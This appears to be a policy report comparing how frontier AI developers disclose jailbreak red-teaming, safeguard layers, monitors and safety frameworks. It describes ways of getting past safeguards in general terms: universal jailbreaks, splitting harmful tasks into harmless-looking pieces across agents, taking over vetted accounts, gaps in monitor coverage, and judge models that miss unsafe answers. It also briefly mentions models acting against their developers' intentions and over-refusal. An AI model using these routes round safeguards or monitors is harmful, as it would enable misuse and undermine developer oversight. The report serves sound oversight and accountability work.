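The most thorough assessment of the frameworks found most of them weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four dimensions: how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them with safeguards, and governs the process.

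Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment any company had already made on each criterion.

The median score for risk treatment, the dimension closest to jailbreak testing, was 21%, and the best-practice score was 54%. SaferAI wants companies to specify their safeguards in advance and keep checking that they work as attackers improve, but it found that companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later. SaferAI also treats red-teaming as a way to discover risks that nobody has thought of yet, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for these. Those low scores don't show that companies rarely test for jailbreaks, because testing known safeguards has a different purpose.

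SaferAI's approach centers on pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection. In a hypothetical example, a company could promise that if its model helps novices complete more than half the steps in a weapons task, it will release the model only if skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours. The company would also have to explain why that level of protection keeps the risk acceptable. This is difficult because the company must say how much risk it will accept. No company scored as high as 25% for doing so.

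The scores measure what companies wrote, and some companies may do more in practice than they promise. Several scores are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% predates its February 2026 framework rewrite, which weakened, removed or moved far more commitments than it strengthened.

### Should there be a pass mark?

Anthropic's best argument for flexibility is its own early experience with precise commitments. Its first policy, in 2023, required evaluations every three months, with a large safety buffer to allow for growth in computing. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late to improve the tests, and that it couldn't make confident predictions about the buffer with its techniques. It then lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the numerical buffer. A pass mark for jailbreaks could become outdated even faster, since a new attack can make last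 month's result irrelevant, and it would also give companies a reason to hire weaker attackers.

Critics reply that flexible promises are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that companies attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to important decisions like pausing development. Outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on. Lowered standards are also easier to notice when the originals included numbers. Google DeepMind's definition of a threshold for AI-driven research once included the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. The company later removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while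 announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

The companies' argument against a fixed pass mark is the stronger one, at least while testing methods are changing so quickly. But it doesn't explain why they can't promise a minimum amount of red-teaming, or promise to publish how long the testers worked and how often they succeeded. Attackers keep adapting, which is a reason to report these facts regularly.

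Anthropic also set a measurable goal without fixing a score. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. The standard would rise as the participants improved. Anthropic would judge the result itself, and it described such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed the goal from its current list on 19 October.

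## What do Anthropic and OpenAI report?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish more about attacks on their safeguards than California's law requires. Anthropic better describes individual red-teaming campaigns against its finished product, including some testers' hours and the cases it disputed. OpenAI gives more figures on how well the bare model resists jailbreaks and more detail on what its testers could see, but doesn't report how long any of its human red-teamers worked.

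Anthropic and OpenAI each published one system card in September and another in November. OpenAI's September card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It reports jailbreak tests of the model without added safeguards in section 5.1 (pages 13 and 14) and evidence on the safeguards in section 10.2. Anthropic's September card covers Fable 5.1. The November cards cover the upgrades, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The Fable 5.2 card covers cybersecurity in chapter 3 and safeguards in chapter 4. According to the outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks in sections 2.2.3 and 2.2.6.

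The table compares the two September cards on the six reporting items.

| Reporting item | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards described | A probe on all traffic, a second model that helps decide what to block, and a weaker model that answers instead | Trained refusals, activation classifiers, a two-stage monitor, account limits and vetted access |
| Attackers and their access | Three named firms; one firm's automated attacker learned of each block | Four unnamed firms that saw which stage blocked them; internal attackers who could read the model's reasoning |
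| Effort | 74 hours and over 6,500 requests from one firm, over 6,700 prompts from another | About 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the automated testing; no human hours |
| Definition of success | A working attack on a test machine, with a severity scale for jailbreaks | More forbidden help than before, from a model that can still do the work |
| Results | No exploits from 24 pieces of code; useful information on 2 of 200 queries | The bare model refused 91.5% to 98.3% of known jailbreak prompts, depending on the subject; the four firms found no qualifying jailbreak |
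| Failures with fixes | 11 candidate jailbreaks, all of which Anthropic ruled to be permitted use | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, which OpenAI says it addressed; number not given |

### How Anthropic grades a jailbreak

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in the summer, it published a detailed list of the harms its cyber classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent. This is unusually useful to outsiders, who can't tell whether a safeguard failed without knowing what it was meant to stop. They can check a disputed case against the list, but it needs updating with each model because what the classifiers are meant to prevent changes between releases.

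Anthropic published its draft severity scale at the same time. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defence. Anthropic wants a shared standard so that developers can sort new findings by urgency and describe the risk to governments in consistent terms. The June order against Fable 5 is a good argument for such a standard. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell AI services, and the scale would be more credible if independent security researchers also contributed to it.

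Because the scale adds four scores, it can understate the danger of a narrow jailbreak. For example, a jailbreak that reliably helps attackers exploit one flaw in software that most hospitals use would score zero for breadth, so it might not reach the top level even if it could cause enormous damage. The assessors can raise the result, which is a sensible protection, but the grade then depends more on their judgement than on the arithmetic.

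### What "no evidence of a critical jailbreak" rests on

Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How much that means depends on how hard people looked, what they looked for and who graded the results.

The search was real but fairly short. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on it, or about nine working days for one person. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Other firms also tested the model, and automated attackers can make many attempts in an hour, but a criminal group that wanted a universal jailbreak could spend months looking for one.

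The samples are also too small to rule out a meaningful failure rate. If Gray Swan's automated attacker had a true success rate of 12% on tasks like the 24 pieces of vulnerable code, it would still fail on all 24 about one time in 20. Its 2 useful answers from 200 queries are consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These estimates also assume that the test tasks resemble what real attackers would try.

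Anthropic also graded the candidates from Trajectory Labs and rejected all of them. In the four sessions that produced a working exploit, the classifiers may have worked exactly as Anthropic designed them to, but the tester still got what an attacker would want. The published dispute is the fullest part of Anthropic's disclosure because readers can see the reasoning and disagree with it.

The reporting is vaguest below the top level. Readers would learn much more from a count of known jailbreaks at each level, including how many remain unfixed, and publishing those numbers wouldn't help anyone reproduce the jailbreaks.

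The June card for the original Fable 5 also reports cyber capability tests that Anthropic ran on the full product, with the classifiers on. Fable 5 performed about as well as its fallback, Opus 4.8, so the classifiers detected the tests as cyber work and worked as intended. But people who write benchmark tasks don't usually try to hide what they are asking for, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect requests from someone who does.

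Anthropic reported mixed results on plain harmful requests, where refusal depends on the model's own training. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Customers who build their own products on the model don't automatically get the standing instructions that improve its results on claude.ai, so it may perform worse in those products than in the claude.ai results.

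### Biology and the August risk report

The Fable 5.2 card reports more of Anthropic's careful testing of biological capability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The graders also found weaknesses in the submissions, and no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

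The September card doesn't report attacks on Anthropic's biological classifiers in the same way. Anthropic could state how many people took part, how long they had and how an expert graded what they got.

The August risk report is meant to fill part of this gap. Its most valuable new disclosure on biology is that the classifiers had not covered contractors' traffic.

The risk report also records changes in Anthropic's rules, which helps readers interpret the company's other claims. Anthropic says on page 14 that it updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and on page 15 that it changed the scope of its redactions. Without this record, a reader comparing two editions could mistake a change in the threshold for a change in the risk.

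Much of the 186-page report is about a different danger, models acting against the company's intentions. The chapter on this starts on page 17 and runs past page 80. It includes about three pages on tests of the monitoring Anthropic uses for its own internal work with the models. This material is relevant to safety but not to jailbreaks, so the report's length is a poor guide to how much evidence it has on misuse by outsiders.

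The system cards are more useful than the risk report on cybersecurity because they describe the named firms' campaigns against the safeguards. The risk report also has a July cut-off, before Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were released.

### OpenAI's layers and how they work together

Section 10.2 of the Astra card publicly summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, a type of document that OpenAI introduced in its current framework. OpenAI says the internal report contains details that could help attackers, and that its leaders relied on it when deciding the safeguards were good enough for release.

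The main model's trained refusals are the first layer of protection. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model, so a good test result on Astra doesn't show that the classifiers for its successor work.

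Every conversation also goes through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks for content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower model, which identifies the type of threat and blocks high-risk responses. The important measure is recall, the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches. Both stages must catch a harmful conversation, so if the first passed on 95% of them and the second caught 90% of those, the whole system would catch 85.5%. Reporting only the slower model's recall would therefore overstate how much the monitor catches.

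OpenAI measures the two stages of its monitor together. Its test examples include borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators and synthetic cases for dangers it hasn't seen in use. Subject experts checked the examples. Because OpenAI chose difficult ones, recall on this set doesn't show what share of harmful conversations the monitor catches in ordinary use. Like other fixed test sets, it also doesn't test how well the monitor handles attackers who adapt.

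OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can switch on for users it considers high-risk. The same request can therefore succeed from a new account and fail from one with a suspicious history. This is a good way to slow down persistent attackers, but it means testers have to say what kind of account they used. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds for acting against accounts, which it says vary between products and will change.

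Vetted access makes an even bigger difference. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for trusted cyber defenders. Even under Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary advanced cyber requests. An attacker might therefore gain more by taking over a trusted account than by finding a clever prompt. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

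Astra also has a monitor for harmful actions that the user never asked for. OpenAI discloses that the monitor doesn't cover one of the programming interfaces, and that in some uses of another it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. Such detail about coverage is rare and useful, and outsiders would benefit from the same detail about the misuse safeguards.

### The bare model's results

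OpenAI's clearest jailbreak figures come from tests without the production safeguards. The table shows the share of known jailbreak prompts each model refused.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
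| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The way OpenAI built the test exaggerates Astra's large improvement over earlier GPT models. Automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past those earlier models, so the models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. That makes Astra's high scores more convincing, although they still come from a fixed set of prompts.

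A second test uses attackers that read the model's answers and adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts, which is a much harder standard. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

The older results also show why it's important to know which layers of safeguards were on during a test. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described that launch's safeguards as the company's "most robust yet". In the later test, the model itself, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to refuse most of the biological prompts, but OpenAI had put much of its effort into the surrounding layers. In its account of the path to Astra, OpenAI says it then invested more in the model itself. GPT-5.6's weak refusals and Astra's strong ones don't show how often an attacker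 would get past the whole system.

A company that buys "GPT-6" also needs to check which model's results apply, because models with that name have different safeguards. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models in the same family, and OpenAI gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6, not the new set for Astra. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's good scores may come from refusing too many requests, including legitimate ones.

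### Who attacked Astra, and for how long

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". The natural way to test whether it has succeeded is to record how long skilled people take to find one, or how long they work without success, but OpenAI doesn't give either figure for Astra.

It gives computing time instead. One part of the automated red-teaming took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running a single chip for almost 23 years. That counts only the computing used to run Astra, not the attacking models. The security company NeuralTrust reports that OpenAI cited over 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6. The lower figure for Astra doesn't show that OpenAI tested it less, or that the testing was thorough, because the 200,000 hours are only part of the total and OpenAI says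 its attackers have become more efficient.

The results of the automated work are more informative. Neither jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems nor systematic variations on them produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found additional jailbreaks that helped with developing exploits. It says it put fixes in place and was still testing them. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found, how much they helped or whether any got past the fixes. This is the vaguest part of OpenAI's disclosure, and it concerns the failures that matter most to users and defenders.

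Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, using people and automated tools. OpenAI doesn't name the firms or say how many testers they used or how many hours they spent, though the card does give hours for Astra's own attacks on other software. Astra took 29 hours to break into one build of a web browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release.

OpenAI is much more open about what the attackers could see. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user could. Many of OpenAI's internal attackers could also read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' private policies. If attackers with this much access fail to find jailbreaks, that is better evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by testers who saw only the public product.

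OpenAI says the four firms found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak must first produce help that the policies forbid. OpenAI then measures how much ability the model loses under the jailbreak, since some jailbreaks get an answer but make the model worse at the task. In cybersecurity, testers try the jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench and then on the whole benchmark. Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench without a jailbreak, so any loss of ability is easy to see.

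The definition is clever and repeatable, but it is tied to one kind of task. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A jailbreak that helped someone plan an intrusion but didn't help with browser exploits might be rated less severe than it should be. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the firms' submitted methods fell short of the criteria.

OpenAI reports more fully on a related problem, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Gray Swan ran a benchmark of 1,810 attacks against Astra with safeguards on and estimated a success rate of 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI names the tester and gives the number of attacks, the number of attempts and the outcome. The same information about jailbreak testing would answer most of what readers want to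 know.

### What SecureBio found

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's biological safeguards by sending a mix of harmful and harmless requests to a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

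So about one in six requests that SecureBio wanted refused got an answer. In OpenAI's own test of the bare model's refusals, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on the most severe biological prompts. Both results can be right, because SecureBio and OpenAI used different prompts and may have different standards for refusal. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in risk. But the gap shows how much a refusal rate depends on who decides what the model should refuse. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing SecureBio's result, which is less flattering than its own.

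Access to separate layers of safeguards helped SecureBio find a weakness in the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its public release. It reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused such requests more often under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

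Versions with the full production safeguards had refused all along. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed that one layer had almost stopped working. If the classifiers had then failed, little other protection would have remained. This is also the best public example of a failure and its fix in OpenAI's newest models, with dates, a cause for concern and a test of the repair.

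### What government testers found

Governments have tested both companies' models, but the published results often cover topics other than jailbreaks. OpenAI's Astra card has two sections on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one under alignment (page 41) and one under how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning (page 70). Section 10.2 has no findings on Astra's safeguards from AISI or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Fable 5.2 card, AISI's testing is also in the alignment chapter.

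AISI broke the cyber safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI has since added layers of safeguards and retrained its models.

OpenAI says AISI also began red-teaming the company's biological safeguards in May 2025, including those on GPT-5, as an ongoing project not tied to any one launch. This is a good arrangement because safeguards change between launches. In the same account, OpenAI's description of its work with CAISI focuses on securing AI agents.

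AISI's latest report on Astra, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), tested whether the models could break into a realistic company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Both versions succeeded. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capability and not how well the safeguards work.

### Where the two companies differ in kind

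Anthropic reports its red-teaming mainly as a series of cases, and OpenAI mainly as measurements. Anthropic names a firm, states how long it worked and explains why the candidate jailbreaks it submitted were rejected, so readers can dispute particular decisions. They will find it harder to tell whether Fable 5.2 resists attacks better than Fable 5, because the firms, tasks and rules can change from one card to the next. OpenAI runs several models on the same prompts in its bare-model tests, which makes progress easier to follow. But readers can't examine any of the new jailbreaks OpenAI found, or judge whether the four firms came close.

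The companies also disagree about what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic considers how much a method adds to what attackers can already do, while OpenAI considers how much forbidden help it unlocks and how capable the model remains. For example, a jailbreak might let a model write exploits for old browser flaws when working exploits for those flaws are already public. OpenAI could rate it as severe under its test, because ExploitBench consists of known flaws. Anthropic would rate it lower on its scale, because attackers wouldn't need the model.

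The two approaches can also lead to different verdicts when every step in an attack looks acceptable. OpenAI's threat model explicitly includes users who combine individually permitted requests into a harmful operation. Anthropic dismissed Trajectory Labs' candidates because Anthropic's policy permitted each request. If Trajectory Labs had brought those sessions to OpenAI, OpenAI might have had to treat some of them as failures.

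## What do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others report?

Of the other developers, Google comes closest to disclosing as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a chapter on the model's safeguards and how well they withstand attack, although most Gemini models get only a short model card. Meta began publishing long safety reports in 2026, and xAI reports refusal and jailbreak figures from automated tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models, so users can remove the safeguards. Jailbreak tests are therefore a much weaker guide to the danger these models pose.

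### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards in an early chapter (from page 8): training, protections that run while the model answers, account monitoring and enforcement, and trusted access for vetted users. A later chapter (pages 55 to 62) covers how well the safeguards against misuse work.

Google splits that later chapter into "coverage" and "adversarial robustness". Coverage normally means whether safeguards catch the kinds of request they are supposed to catch, and robustness means whether they still do so when someone is trying to get past them. A classifier that blocks every plain request for ransomware has good coverage, but it isn't robust if an attacker can get the same code by asking for it in ten harmless-looking pieces. Companies that report one refusal rate often don't make clear which of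 the two they measured.

The robustness pages of Google's report have separate sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm. In this respect the report is broader than Anthropic's September card, which has no section on attacks against its biological classifiers. Google also explains how it evaluates a jailbreak's severity (from page 58). Google is one of the companies helping Anthropic develop a shared severity scale, but until developers adopt one, a "severe" jailbreak may not mean the same thing in both companies' documents.

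Google devotes pages 21 to 54 to assessing the model's dangerous capabilities and about five pages to its robustness against attack. Harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways, gets about fourteen pages on its own.

The report's capability assessments include a section on independent outside testing for each of the three misuse risks: weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The safeguards chapter has no section on outside testing, so the outsiders who tested Argon may not have tried to break its safeguards.

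Some users don't face those safeguards. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that Google was first giving the model to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google's public account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October. Fairwind members have little reason to look for a jailbreak, so jailbreak results on the public version are irrelevant to them. The security of their accounts matters far more, as it does for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue.

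### Gemini models with only a card

Google's disclosure varies much more between models than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The table shows what accompanied its main releases since early 2025.

| Model | Document | What it offers on safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Card, weeks after launch | An outside expert called it "meager" |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Card and full safety report | Threat models and capability tests |
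| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Card | Automated results, given as changes from an earlier model |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Card | Refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card on several subjects |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Card | A general statement that Google is improving jailbreak resistance |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Card and full safety report | A chapter on misuse safeguards, including jailbreaks |
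| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | No card on Google's list by 23 November | |

Google DeepMind appears never to have published a full safety report for Gemini 3.5. On 29 July, ten weeks after the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card came out, the only full report on the company's frontier safety page was for Gemini 3 Pro. The company says these reports contain its full results, while model cards are summaries. In November, its dated list, *Model cards*, had cards for the Flash, Flash-Lite and audio versions of Gemini 3.5 but none for a Pro version.

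Google's policy may explain the gap. In 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series, so Google could reasonably count the Gemini 3 Pro report as covering it. But a company decides which models belong to a family, and safeguards may change between models in the same family. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out six months after Gemini 3 Pro, and a jailbreak result can go out of date much sooner than that.

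Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, raised a related concern at the time, warning that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions it had fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, which can make it behave very differently. Jailbreak results would be most useful for a specialised cybersecurity version.

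The cards that Google does publish are hard to use on their own. For the rules on acceptable use, the Gemini 3.6 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. The web version of that card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. This saves repetition but makes it difficult to tell which statements Google checked again for the new model.

The results can be just as hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists internal safety results as percentage-point changes in performance and warns that they come from automated evaluations, "not human evaluation or red teaming". The warning is helpful, but the changes alone don't show how often the model gives unsafe answers. A drop of three percentage points from one model to the next could mean a fall from 4% to 1% or from 40% to 37%, and a reader can't tell which without the earlier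 figure.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states, among the model's limitations, that the company is "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance" and has recently strengthened its protections against severe risks. The statement includes no figure, so readers can't use it to check whether the next model is any better.

Google DeepMind is more candid about uncertainty in its fuller report on the model, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. It says it chose its weapons scenarios using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement, and it calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". This uncertainty also affects red-teaming, because the scenarios help determine which requests the safeguards should block. If the scenarios are wrong, a team can stop every attack in its plan and still miss the most important one.

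### Late and missing reports

Google's best-known lapse came in late March 2025, when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model, without a safety report. The report was still missing on 9 April, according to Fortune (2025). Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published the report, a model card, later in April.

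That spring, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and safety experts criticised it too. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Each company decided for itself which models needed a report. California's SB 53 has since required reports for models above a computing threshold, but companies still decide for models below it.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November that Google was releasing the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Thirteen days later, Google DeepMind's list still had no card for it, although the list did include a card for another model that Google had updated on 5 November. Google may regard the Argon report as covering Carbon too. If so, it would help if Google said so on the list, and said whether the two models run behind the same classifiers,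 because models that share a name can have quite different protections, as GPT-6 Sol and Luna do.

### Meta's new reports

Meta has improved a great deal since Llama 4. When it introduced its Safety & Preparedness Reports on 8 April 2026, it promised to publish its findings and test methods, and to say "where our evaluations fell short" and what it did in response. A report that fully kept this promise would cover most of the six reporting items, including failures and fixes, which other companies often leave out. However, Meta did not commit to reporting how long testers work or specify how much detail it would give about its test methods.

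Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining risks were acceptable for Muse Spark's "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Meta controls the standing instructions, filters and accounts in that assistant, so the conclusion wouldn't automatically apply to products that other developers build on the model.

The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published on 9 July 2026, found that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that several layers of protection reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model on that basis.

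Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark 1.1 therefore depends on its safeguards, because a successful jailbreak could give an attacker the use of a model that Meta itself rates as high risk. The most important evidence in the report is whatever supports Meta's claim that it "validated" those safeguards. Who the attackers were, how many hours they spent and how often they succeeded matter more here than the capability scores. Meta's own preparedness, red-teaming and security teams wrote the report, so Meta is also judging its own work.

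Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a reasoning mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and concludes that the risk levels are the same as for Muse Spark. If one agent in such a mode divides a harmful job into parts, each of the others may receive only a harmless-looking piece and so not refuse it. A test that sends single prompts to a single agent would miss this, so a company needs to say which mode its red team attacked.

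Meta released Muse Spark's successor, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. The company describes it as a model for personal and professional agents and offers it to developers through an API (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). The question of how safe Muse Spark is outside Meta's own assistant therefore applies in practice to Muse Wonder.

Much of what Meta has published on its newest agents is about protecting users, not preventing jailbreaks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports on protections for people who hand tasks to an agent. Shortly before, Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, had explained how Meta's Muse agent works so that users could judge how far to trust it. These protections matter when an agent can read someone's email or spend their money. But in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so success at protecting users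 is little evidence that an agent resists jailbreaks.

### xAI's automated tests

xAI reports jailbreak results in a compact form that is easy to compare from one Grok model to the next. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company ran thousands of queries in six languages and had a model judge the answers. It measured how often Grok answered requests it should refuse, both as plain requests and with jailbreaks added.

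In August 2025, the same month these figures appeared, xAI promised in its framework to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Readers could therefore compare these figures with a published limit, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes possible.

The comparison depends on the judge's accuracy, though. Suppose a model really answers 6% of forbidden queries and the judge misses a third of those answers. The measured rate would be 4%, and the model would pass. A company could deal with this by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions and publishing how often they agreed with the judge.

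xAI also tests Grok as an agent. For xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it used AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that require a model to take a series of actions, and ran it both with and without jailbreaks. Running both versions is good practice, because the difference between them shows how much the jailbreaks added. AgentHarm is also public, so outsiders can repeat the test. The drawback is that the attacks are public as well, and a developer can prepare for them. A second benchmark in the card, AgentDojo, measures resistance to prompt injection, not to jailbreaks.

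xAI chooses the queries and jailbreaks in advance, so its tests don't show how long a skilled person would need to break the model. Trajectory Labs' attack on Fable 5.1 was short, but it gave some evidence about this.

It can also be unclear which model a passage in a card describes. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI describes training "Grok 4 Code" to follow instructions from developers and users as long as these don't conflict with the company's policy message. xAI may have trained both models the same way, or it may have reused the text from another document.

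xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, keeps the division between malicious use and loss of control. It adds assessments of Grok's abilities in three areas: weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 can run as one agent or as several, so the question about Muse Spark Contemplating applies here too. xAI has since released Grok 4.5, and the testing organisation FAR.AI developed a successful attack on it for just $58, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

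### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral

None of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had published a safety framework by September 2026, but a company without a framework may still publish test results. The results can appear in a technical paper, where people looking for a safety report may miss them.

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* listed no chemical or biological evaluation for DeepSeek's R1 model, compared with more than ten for Claude Opus 4. Two months later, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) in Nature, with a safety assessment in the supplementary material. The assessment included jailbreak tests of R1 with and without the risk-control system that DeepSeek recommends for services. The model was much easier to jailbreak without that system.

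DeepSeek's disclosure does cover attacks, and it reports the two conditions separately, which is better practice than many larger companies follow. But it is old, and DeepSeek has since released V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers succeeded against V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time, in some cases with a public jailbreak written for its predecessor.

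Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, rather than only training the model to refuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

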